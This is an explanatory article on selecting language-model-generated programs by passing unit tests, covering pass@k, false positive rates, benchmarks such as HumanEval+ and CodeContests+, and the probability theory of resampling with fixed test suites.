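# Selecting generated code by passing tests: test-suite strength and false positives

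## What it means to select a program by its tests

Language models can write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. A model generates a program one small piece of text at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so the same description yields different programs on different runs, only some of which work. To select a program by its tests, a system generates many programs with the model, runs them against a set of tests, and returns one that passes. This method, also known as repeated sampling or resampling, uses computing time when someone uses the model and does not change the model.

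The gains from selecting programs by tests can be large. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program each. Drawing 100 programs per problem and keeping one that passed the tests raised the figure to 77.5%. Choosing among 100 programs without tests, by the average probability the model assigned to each program's text, gave 44.5%, so most of the improvement depended on selecting with tests. But the same tests also scored the chosen programs, so the 77.5% could include incorrect programs that passed.

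The procedure has four steps.

1. The model receives a task description, usually a few lines of prose with the name of the function to write, and sometimes with sample inputs and outputs.
2. The model writes N programs, the candidates. More randomness in the sampling helps when N is large, because near-identical programs add little. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature (the setting that controls randomness) was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100.
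3. The system runs the candidates on the selecting suite, the tests that decide which program it returns. It does so inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, since generated code can do damage.
4. The system returns one program, or none if nothing passes.

A system may draw all N candidates first or stop at the first one that passes. If the draws are independent and any passing program will do, stopping early saves computing time without changing the chance that the returned program is correct. Larger systems add stages. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for programming contests that draws a large number of candidates, discards those that fail the examples in the problem statement, and clusters the rest to pick at most ten for submission.

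### Unit tests and the benchmarks that supply them

A unit test consists of an input and the output that a correct program must give for it. In a minimal example from OpenAI's dataset card for HumanEval, the task is to write a function named `return1`, and the test checks that it returns 1. Each HumanEval task includes a prompt, a reference solution, tests and the name of the function to call. Many test suites also impose a time limit, so a program that gives the right answers can still fail if it is too slow.

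Four benchmarks, or standard collections of tasks, recur in research on the subject. Each HumanEval task is to write a single Python function, and Chen and colleagues count 7.7 tests per problem. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) presents MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks assembled with the help of crowdworkers. Each task has three tests, which the model sees in its prompt. CodeContests, which Li and colleagues released with AlphaCode, consists of programming contest problems. Competitors see a few example tests, and their submissions are judged on hidden tests. SWE-bench tasks are reported issues in open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, and tests from the project are used to determine whether it resolves the issue.

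A finite test suite cannot establish that a program is correct if the program accepts unlimited inputs. For any list of tests, someone could write a program that stores the expected answers and returns wrong answers for all other inputs. Models rarely do this. Austin and colleagues found that solutions that passed the given tests for MBPP tasks usually passed held-out tests too. More often, a faulty program handles the kinds of input the test writer thought of but mishandles some other kind.

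A mathematical proof would show that a program is correct, which passing tests does not. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, call such proof the ideal, but they point out that formal verification is hard even within narrow domains and that no verifier exists for arbitrary problems. Benchmarks therefore use hand-written tests, which are few because they take a lot of work to write.

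### A wrong program that passes

HumanEval's task number 30 asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reproduce this answer from CodeGen-6B, an older and fairly weak model:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The mistake is `int(item)`, which converts each number to an integer by cutting off anything after the decimal point. The condition at the end is right. The original suite's four tests use two lists that mix positive and negative numbers, one list of negatives, and one empty list. Every number in them is an integer, which the conversion leaves unchanged, so the program passes all four.

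Given a list holding 0.5 and 2.7, the same program returns 0 and 2. Both values are wrong, and 0 is not positive. The program fails the larger suite of EvalPlus, a project by Liu and colleagues that adds tests to existing benchmarks, because that suite includes floats (numbers with a decimal point). Only floats with a nonzero fractional part expose the error. The program would have passed a test using 2.0, because Python treats 2 and 2.0 as equal.

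It seems fair to call the program wrong, even though the description never mentions fractions, because the description uses the word "numbers" and the function accepts any list. Other cases are less clear. Stroebl and colleagues observe that many tasks don't define how to handle unusual inputs, such as an empty list given to a sorting function, and some programs count as wrong only because they resolve the ambiguity differently from the test writer.

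Wrong programs can also pass by chance or because the test inputs are too small. Liu and colleagues show a ChatGPT program for HumanEval's task 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order, but on the original inputs they happened to come out sorted. Stroebl and colleagues found a program whose only fault was being too slow, and it timed out on larger inputs.

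### Four outcomes and their rates

Every candidate is either correct or wrong, and it either passes the selecting suite or fails it.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Wrong** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The rates that researchers use are ratios of these four counts.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | (TP + FN) / all candidates | Chance that a candidate is correct |
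| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Chance that a wrong program passes |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Chance that a correct program fails |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Chance that a passing program is correct |
| Wrong share among accepted | FP / (TP + FP) | Chance that a passing program is wrong |

Stroebl and colleagues also use two terms from the theory of proof systems. Completeness is one minus the false negative rate, and soundness is one minus the false positive rate.

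The false positive rate and the wrong share among accepted have the same numerator, and it is easy to take one for the other. They can be very far apart. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates for a task and every correct one passes. With invented counts:

| Task and suite | Correct | Wrong | Wrong but passing | False positive rate | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, strict suite | 800 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 10 / 810 = 1.2% |
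| Easy task, lax suite | 800 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80 / 880 = 9.1% |
| Hard task, strict suite | 20 | 980 | 49 | 5% | 49 / 69 = 71% |

The strict suite lets through one wrong program in twenty on both tasks. On the easy task a passing program is almost certainly right, and on the hard task it is probably wrong, because there are so few correct programs for the 49 impostors to hide among. Even the lax suite gives a more trustworthy result on the easy task than the strict suite gives on the hard one. In general, if p is the single-sample accuracy, f the false positive rate, and no correct program fails, the wrong share among accepted is

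(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p].

Measured values show a similar spread. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, Stroebl and colleagues estimate a single-sample accuracy of 0.87 on HumanEval's easier tasks and 0.13 on its harder ones, with a false positive rate of 0.25. With these numbers, the formula gives the share of passing programs that are wrong as about 4% on the easier tasks and 63% on the harder ones.

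Someone who has to use the returned program cares about the share of passing programs that are wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, is closer to a property of the test suite. It also depends on the model, because a suite that catches every crash and syntax error may still miss the subtler mistakes of a better model. Papers do not always distinguish these terms. Stroebl and colleagues refer to a model's "false positive rate", but their main comparison concerns accuracy among passing programs, which is precision.

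Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which programs are correct. In practice, researchers run the candidates on a reference suite, a stronger set of tests not used in the selection, and count a candidate as wrong if it fails. They count a wrong program as correct if it also passes the reference suite, so the measured number of false positives is a lower bound if the reference suite contains no errors.

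### What pass@k measures

The usual summary of repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result then varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (they used 200, for k up to 100), count the c programs that pass, and compute

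pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no passing program. With five programs of which one passes, there are ten possible pairs and six of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A tempting shortcut takes the observed pass rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − 0.8², which is 0.36. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

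The formula is statistically sound, but c counts programs that pass the tests, and people usually interpret pass@k as if those programs were correct. False positives inflate the result, and the inflation can grow with k. Suppose a model never solves a task, but each candidate has a 1% chance of passing anyway. Measured pass@1 is 1%, a negligible error. Measured pass@100 is 63%, while true pass@100, the chance that at least one of the hundred candidates is correct, is zero. False negatives lower measured pass@k.

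Selecting a program by its tests also assumes that the system has those tests. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that has the unit tests in advance and picks the best of k samples. A system that selects with the benchmark's own tests attains pass@k automatically, and its false positives go undetected. Li and colleagues avoid this with n@k, which lets a system generate k candidates but submit only n of them to the hidden tests. The system must choose those n using only what a human competitor would see. Pass@k is the upper bound, where the system may submit all k candidates.

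Chen and colleagues tested this kind of selection on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 contest problems. They drew 1,000 Codex programs per problem, kept those that passed the three public examples, and scored the survivors on the full tests. On the introductory problems, a random candidate passed the full tests 4.1% of the time and a random survivor 22.8%. At least one of the 1,000 candidates passed on 25.0% of the problems (pass@1000), so filtering with three examples came close to the best possible result, which is better than one might expect from so few tests. The full tests also have gaps (Stroebl and colleagues list APPS among the benchmarks with this problem), so some of the programs counted in the 22.8% may be wrong.

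Pass@k is still in everyday use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and reports pass@1 on the EvalPlus version of HumanEval, which has about 764 tests per problem.

### Three ways to choose

The simplest selector returns any candidate that passes every test. It checks each program separately and returns nothing if none pass. Sampling more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but for a given task it does not change the expected proportion of passing programs that are correct. This proportion sets an upper limit on the selector's success rate, called the precision ceiling.

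A selector can also rank the candidates by test score, such as the share of tests passed, and return the highest-scoring one. This method always returns a program, even when every candidate fails at least one test, so the program it returns may be known to be faulty. When several candidates pass every test, they tie, and the selector does no better than picking one of them at random.

In selection by agreement, the system runs all candidates on the same inputs, groups those whose outputs match on every input, and returns a member of the largest group. This requires inputs but no expected outputs, so it can be used when nobody has written down the right answers. The method assumes that correct programs agree with one another while wrong ones produce different outputs, which is plausible when the model usually gets the task right. Stroebl and colleagues report, citing earlier research, that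 majority voting can lower accuracy on hard tasks, where many candidates may share a mistake.

In an invented pool of ten candidates for the positive-numbers task, six contain the `int()` mistake, three are correct, and one wrongly keeps zeros. The last fails one of the four original tests because that test's list contains a zero. The other nine pass all four, so a selector that takes any passing program returns a wrong one six times in nine, and so does ranking by score. Grouping by outputs on the four original inputs puts those nine together and again leaves the choice to chance. Adding an input with a fractional number but no expected output splits the nine into six wrong programs and three correct ones, so selection by agreement always returns a wrong program. If six candidates had been correct and three had contained the mistake, the same input would have made agreement always return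 a correct program. When the expected output is included, the new test removes the `int()` programs from either pool, and all three selectors return a correct program.

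## Re-testing accepted programs with larger test suites

Researchers can estimate what share of accepted programs are wrong by running a reference suite on programs that passed a task's original tests and measuring the share that fail. If they also know how many programs failed the original tests, they can calculate the false positive rate. Audits of SWE-bench patches use the same method.

The estimate can be too low, because wrong programs that also pass the larger suite go uncounted. It can also be too high, because a mistaken test makes a correct program look like a false positive. Mistaken tests have become a bigger problem as suites have grown, because software that generates tests in bulk easily produces invalid ones.

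### How EvalPlus enlarged HumanEval

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, an enlarged version of HumanEval, in two stages. Their tool, EvalPlus, first gives ChatGPT a task's reference solution and a few of its existing test inputs, and asks it to think of difficult new ones. Three prompts give about 30 seed inputs per task. A language model is useful here because some tasks need inputs with a particular structure, such as a palindrome, which random generators seldom produce. But using one to write hundreds of inputs for every task would be too slow and expensive.

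The second stage therefore relies on mutation. EvalPlus picks an input from the pool, makes a small change that suits its data type, and puts the result back in the pool for further changes. It raises or lowers an integer by one, and it removes, repeats or alters part of a string. In a list, it removes, repeats, adds or alters an item, and the same rules apply to the items inside the list. EvalPlus tries to produce 1,000 more inputs this way, within an hour per task. These changes keep each value's type, so they never turn an integer into a fraction. The fractional inputs that expose the `int()` mistake in the positive-numbers task presumably came from ChatGPT's seeds.

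EvalPlus uses differential testing. It runs the candidate and the reference solution on the same input and fails the candidate if the outputs differ, so nobody writes the expected outputs by hand. If the input breaks the rules of the task, a difference doesn't show that the candidate is wrong, because the reference solution may return anything. To filter out such inputs, Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions, such as n > 0, for 83 of the 164 tasks.

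Differential testing also fails if the reference solution is wrong, as some of HumanEval's were. Liu and colleagues reimplemented all of them, compared the new versions with the old, and found 18 defects, equal to 11% of the tasks. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. Task 124 requires a program that checks whether a date is valid. Its reference solution has a condition meant to reject the 31st in months of 30 days, but a pair of brackets is missing, so under Python's precedence rules it rejects the 31st in every month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. None of the original test inputs exposed the error, so the reference solution was itself a false positive.

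The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The original average falls to 7.3 without the random checks in four tasks, which had about 100 each. The new totals range from 12 to 1,100 tests per task. Liu and colleagues also planned to extend MBPP, and the enlarged version is called MBPP+.

### What the larger suite revealed

In 2023, Liu and colleagues re-scored 26 models on HumanEval+. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures and generated one more by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Almost every score fell, with relative drops of up to 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100.

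Newer models have long since overtaken these, but the results still say a good deal about the original tests. Greedy decoding gives one program per task, so the published percentages can be converted back into counts out of 164. Counting a program as wrong if it fails HumanEval+ gives both error rates:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong share among accepted | False positive rate |
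|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 / 145 = 14% | 20 / 39 = 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 / 120 = 13% | 16 / 60 = 27% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 70 | 15 / 85 = 18% | 15 / 94 = 16% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 10 / 54 = 19% | 10 / 120 = 8% |

The share of accepted programs that are wrong hardly differs between the models, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, is six times as high for GPT-4 as for CodeGen-16B. A handful of simple tests could expose the errors in most of CodeGen's wrong programs. GPT-4 made far fewer errors, but the original tests missed half of its wrong programs.

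The effect of sampling more programs also depends on the model. For CodeGen-6B, the larger suite lowered pass@1 by 4.1 points (from 27.7% to 23.6%) and pass@100 by 8.1 points (from 72.7% to 64.6%). For ChatGPT, the drop shrank from 6.9 points at pass@1 to 2.9 at pass@100, because in 100 attempts ChatGPT usually wrote at least one program that also passed the larger suite. A system that selects with the original tests cannot distinguish that program from the false positives, so it may select a wrong one. Resampling experiments scored on HumanEval+ measure the resulting loss of accuracy directly.

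Some models' rankings also changed. With greedy decoding, two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests (73.2% and 71.3%, against 73.2%), but both scored higher on HumanEval+ (64.6% and 67.1%, against 63.4%). WizardCoder's lead is only two tasks, and ChatGPT had the better pass@1 on both suites under random sampling, so that lead may be noise. Phind-CodeLlama's lead is better supported, because under random sampling it was already 2.2 points ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, and its lead grew to 4.5 points on the larger suite.

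### Sixteen tests in place of 764

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as many errors. They treated this as a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest tests that together meet every requirement on a list. A greedy algorithm gives an approximate answer. The result depends on what counts as a requirement, and they tried three definitions.

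- Branch coverage requires the subset to run every branch of code that the full suite runs.
- Mutant killing starts from copies of the reference solution with one small bug each, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The subset must catch every buggy copy that the full suite catches.
- Sample killing uses real mistakes. The subset must catch every wrong program by other models that the full suite catches. Liu and colleagues left out the programs of the model under evaluation, so that its own errors could not influence the choice of tests.

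The results below are for greedy decoding, and the test counts include the original HumanEval tests.

| Tests used | Average per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen by branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen by mutant killing | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen by sample killing | about 13.8 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Chosen by all three | about 16.1 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
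| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Adding six or seven tests per task lowered GPT-4's score by 10.4 points, compared with 12.2 points on the full suite. The size of the drop depends heavily on which tests are added. The suites chosen by branch coverage and by mutant killing are almost the same size, but the mutant-killing suite lowered GPT-4's score by more than twice as much. Test coverage is a weak guide to a suite's strength because a test can run a faulty line of code without giving it an input that exposes the fault.

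Liu and colleagues could choose the few tests in the reduced suite only after generating hundreds and collecting wrong programs from many models. The finding is therefore most useful when many candidates will be tested on the same tasks, as in a benchmark. Someone with a new task and no collection of wrong programs can select tests only by branch coverage and mutant killing, which reproduced much less of the fall in pass rates.

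### AlphaCode's estimates for contest problems

A year before EvalPlus, Li and colleagues checked accepted programs by hand. For each dataset, they randomly selected 50 problems for which a small AlphaCode model had produced a program that passed the tests, and examined one passing program per problem. They looked for wrong programs and for correct ones that were too slow to meet the problem's limits.

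| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs drawn per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before added tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues call the "wrong" column a false positive rate, but they examined only accepted programs, so it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Samples of 50 also leave wide margins of error. The 4% is two programs out of 50, which is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 14%.

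The number of programs drawn affects these figures. A problem enters the sample if any candidate passes, so drawing more programs adds problems for which the only passing programs are false positives. This may help explain why the HumanEval figure, 30% after 200 attempts by a weak model, is higher than the 13% to 19% that EvalPlus reports for single attempts. It also makes the 4% for the final version of CodeContests more impressive, since that figure was measured with a million samples per problem.

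APPS had almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet twice the share of its accepted programs were wrong. Its problems are harder and the model had more attempts, so the two rows do not isolate the effect of the tests. They do show that the number of tests is a poor guide to this share when the tasks differ. Li and colleagues add that some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high, and that many tests may cover similar cases.

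The CodeContests team strengthened the dataset's tests by mutating existing inputs, changing numbers and swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. They also removed validation and test problems that still had too few tests, so the drop in the false positive rate from 62% to 4% reflects both better tests and the loss of the worst-tested problems. Slow programs still often passed. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the data, does not show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters, and long inputs often expose slow algorithms.

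Contest organisers sometimes publish their complete tests, so researchers can measure how much a partial set would miss. For *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 problems from China's national informatics olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest, with an average of 32 official tests each. When they scored models on growing portions of these tests, every model's score declined, including those of strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so the decline shows that the later tests rejected programs that a smaller portion of the same suite had accepted.

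### Treating a suite as a classifier

Contest sites hold millions of human submissions that an official judge has already marked correct or wrong. Researchers can use these verdicts to score a test suite as a classifier, counting the wrong programs it accepts and the correct ones it rejects. *CodeContests+*, by a separate team at ByteDance (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did this with 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, taking up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs per problem.

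For more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions. One cause was invalid input. Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests obeyed the constraints of their problems. For example, a problem may ask for an ordering of tasks and promise that no task depends on itself, directly or through others. If mutating an input creates a circular dependency, no right answer exists and a correct program may crash. The other cause was that the dataset stored only one right answer, even though many problems allow several.

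These results are compatible with the 4% that Li and colleagues reported on the smaller and more carefully filtered validation set. They also show why a low share of wrong programs does not prove that a suite is good, because a suite that rejects every program has no false positives either.

For each problem in the replacement suite, CodeContests+, a language model writes two programs. One generates inputs, including large and awkward ones, and the other checks them against the stated constraints and reports violations so that the model can correct the generator. The model also writes a checker that recognises alternative right answers. With an average of 25 tests per problem, the new suite classified both correct and wrong submissions with high accuracy on over 80% more problems than CodeContests did with 101. With 98 tests per problem, the gain was close to 100%. Most of the gain therefore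 came from the first 25 well-made tests, much as in Liu and colleagues' reduced suite.

Two later papers compared CodeContests+ with competing test suites, and their results disagree. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 problems and first removed every invalid input from every suite. Both included TACO, a dataset whose test inputs come directly from a language model, and HardTests, a 2025 collection of synthetic tests. The table converts their results into false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR). For *CodeHacker*, it covers the 1,000 problems with ordinary output checking.

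| Suite | FPR, Zhou and colleagues | FNR, Zhou and colleagues | FPR, Shi and colleagues | FNR, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |

CodeContests has the lowest false positive rate of the four in the first comparison and the highest in the second, probably because of invalid inputs. These inputs make programs fail whether or not the programs are correct, which lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Without them, CodeContests accepts nearly a quarter of wrong submissions. Shi and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in CodeContests+, where removing the few invalid inputs made the suite reject slightly fewer wrong programs.

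But invalid inputs cannot explain everything. Shi and colleagues found 99.66% of the inputs in CodeContests+ to be valid, yet its false negative rate is 31.6% in one comparison and 4.0% in the other. The choice of problems, the programming languages, the time limits and the output checkers may all contribute. Shi and colleagues tested only C++ programs and copied the official compiler setup, which should reduce spurious failures. A suite's error rate therefore depends partly on the system that runs the tests, and can change a great deal from one system to another. In both comparisons, CodeContests+ accepts fewer wrong programs than TACO, and TACO accepts fewer than HardTests.

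### Tests aimed at particular wrong programs

In programming contests, "hacking" a rival's program means finding a valid input on which it fails. CodeHacker automates this with a language model that reads a wrong submission, runs small experiments on it and writes code to generate an input that should break it. A hack counts only if the input satisfies the problem's constraints, the reference solution handles it and the target program fails. The targets had passed a dataset's tests but been rejected by the official judge. The success rate depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of its targets, but only 24% with extended reasoning switched off.

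Adding these inputs to CodeContests+ reduced the false positive rate from 14.3% to 3.7% on ordinary problems. The false negative rate rose from 4.0% to 4.1%, and Shi and colleagues attribute such rejections to hidden bugs in officially accepted programs. They may be right, but flawed tests or a stricter time limit could also raise the rate. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the generated inputs and found all of them valid, which supports the hidden-bug explanation.

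A suite built to defeat known wrong programs will do well against them, so it should also be tested on new ones. Shi and colleagues re-scored recent models with the added inputs, and pass@1 fell by between 1.7 and 3.5 points. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. These shares are well below those for HumanEval in 2023, at least partly because CodeContests+ was already a much stronger suite. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash swapped places, but they were only 0.2 points apart before and after, which is too little to support a ranking.

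Circular measurement is most severe in *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from leading contests. *AetherCode* gathered more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong for each problem. It generated tests automatically, then recruited 67 experienced competitors to write more tests that would defeat the wrong solutions still passing. The final suite accepts every correct solution in the collection and rejects every wrong one. Because the experts wrote tests against these same solutions, the perfect score is weak evidence that the suite would reject other wrong programs. Even if nobody had seen the wrong solutions in advance, rejecting 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14%. Since a small collection might not be enough, a panel of ICPC gold medallists also reviewed the tests for every problem.

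### From human submissions to model candidates

Most of these classifier measurements use programs written by people, and models' mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues tested their method, AutoCode, on both kinds of program. Its test suites had a false positive rate of 3.7% on human submissions and 1.3% on programs by language models, which suggests that the models' errors were easier to catch. But the second test also used different problems and a newer model to write the tests, and these changes may explain the difference. The rates on HumanEval ranged from 8% to 51% among models, so a rate measured in one setting may not apply in another.

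The mix of correct and wrong programs differs too. Researchers often choose roughly equal numbers of each, whereas a model facing a hard problem may write 19 wrong programs for every correct one. At Shi and colleagues' error rates for CodeContests+, 13% of accepted programs are wrong if half the candidates are correct, and 74% are wrong if one candidate in twenty is correct. With CodeHacker's inputs added, the second share is still 42%. (The earlier formula for the wrong share of accepted programs holds when no correct program fails. With a false negative rate of m, the last p in it becomes p(1 − m).) A suite that looks strict on a balanced set of submissions can therefore be too weak to select programs for a problem that the model rarely solves.

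### Officially accepted programs that later failed

The classifier studies all treat the official verdict as correct, but official test suites also miss errors. The Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site, lets users attack accepted programs with new inputs. UOJ-Bench, a collection drawn from that site, includes 1,046 submissions that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input a user found. The collection contains only broken programs, so it can't be used to estimate what share of accepted programs are broken.

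*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar cases from an automated search. The researchers trained a model, Arbiter, to judge a program from its source code and the problem statement, without the official tests or a reference solution. They also trained it to write an input generator when it predicts a fault, meant to produce an input that exposes the fault. A separate judge then checks that the input is valid and that the program fails on it. For 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) contests, experienced programmers had to write the validity checks, because the organisers publish tests and solutions but no validators.

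Deng and colleagues describe two submissions that passed USACO's official tests but failed on valid new inputs from Arbiter. They call such cases rare, and two examples are too few to estimate a rate. Among the UOJ-Bench programs that had passed the standard tests, Arbiter found a breaking input for 51%, and GPT-5.5, with no tools, found one for 77%. In about three-quarters of Arbiter's successes, the program gave a wrong answer; the rest included programs that crashed or ran out of time. Arbiter can also miss wrong programs, as it did for about half of this set.

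## What theory predicts when samples grow and tests stay fixed

Re-testing gives error rates for programs a model has already written. Researchers put such rates into a probability model to predict what happens when a system draws more candidates. They predict that a system that returns any passing program will improve up to a limit and stay there, while one that returns the highest-scoring program can improve at first and then get worse.

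### The success formula

For a single task, p is again the single-sample accuracy and f the false positive rate. The true positive rate, τ, is one minus the false negative rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = τp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the system draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes. It returns a correct program on the first draw with probability a. To do so on the second draw, the first candidate must fail and the second must be correct and pass, which has probability (1 − s)a. For the third draw the probability is (1 − s)²a, and so on. Adding up N draws gives the chance of returning a correct program:

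S_N = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1) a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for a system that draws all N candidates first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random. The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time. Because these times are independent of which candidates pass, picking an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to taking the accepted candidate that arrives first. The formula counts a task with no accepted candidate as a failure.

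The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the precision ceiling and does not depend on N.

The table applies the formula to two tasks. In both, every correct program passes (τ = 1) and 5% of wrong programs pass (f = 0.05), but the model solves one task in 10% of its attempts and the other in 0.1%.

| N | Success, p = 0.1 | True pass@N, p = 0.1 | Success, p = 0.001 | True pass@N, p = 0.001 |
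|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 69% | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 69% | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 63% |
| No limit | 69% | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |

With 1,000 samples on the harder task, the model has probably written a correct program, but about 50 wrong programs also pass, and the system cannot distinguish them from a correct one. The ceiling arises because passing the suite multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only τ/f, which is 20 here. The odds go from 1:9 to 20:9 on the easier task and from 1:999 to 20:999 on the harder one.

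On a single task with a pass/fail filter, the probability of success levels off as N grows but never falls, because each extra draw adds a nonnegative term to that probability. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance and using the saved draws on unfinished tasks raised success by 0.56 points on average.

A suite's false positives do little damage while N is small. Without them, the system would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − τp)^N. Iyengar shows that false positives lower this probability by at most N·f(1 − p), an upper limit on the chance that any wrong candidate passes. If one wrong program in 10,000 passes, false positives lower the success probability by at most one percentage point with 100 samples.

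False negatives also lower the ceiling when wrong programs can pass, because rejecting correct programs leaves a larger share of wrong ones among those accepted. If the suite in the first example rejected half of the correct programs, the ceiling would drop from 69% to 53%. Stroebl and colleagues point out that false negatives matter little for a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof, because the system can keep sampling until a correct proof passes. In the formula, if f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero. With a single sample, a filter can only lower success or leave it unchanged. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench, where a language model scored single patches. Discarding the patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

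Drawing more samples cannot take a model past its precision ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues therefore state that if a stronger model's single-sample accuracy is higher than a weaker model's ceiling, the weaker model cannot match one attempt by the stronger model, however many samples it draws. In the first example, the weaker model would lose to any model that solves the task more than 69% of the time.

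Some systems set no limit on N and retry until a candidate passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that such a system makes 1/s model calls on average, and that its chance of ending with a wrong program equals the share of accepted programs that are wrong. On the easier task above, that means about 7 calls and a 31% chance of error, and on the harder task about 20 calls and a 98% chance of error. Errors also build up when a system uses this policy at each step of a chain. If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, a chain of ten steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

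A better suite raises success at every sample size above one. In the formula, lowering f reduces s but leaves a unchanged, and every term in the series after the first grows as s shrinks. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) prove a similar result in *T1* for a toy model with two possible answers, where the system always returns an answer and breaks ties at random.

### How far a filter shifts the choice

Selection changes which programs a system is likely to return. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(y) be the chance that the model writes program y in one draw, and Q(y) the chance that the system returns y, given that it returns something. The divergence is

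D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y)/P(y)),

summed over all programs. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection concentrates on programs that the model rarely writes.

For a filter, the calculation takes one line. A program that fails has Q(y) = 0. A program that passes has Q(y) = P(y)/s, because the filter removes the failures and scales up everything else equally. The logarithm is therefore log(1/s) for every program that the system can return, and so is the average:

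D(Q‖P) = log(1/s).

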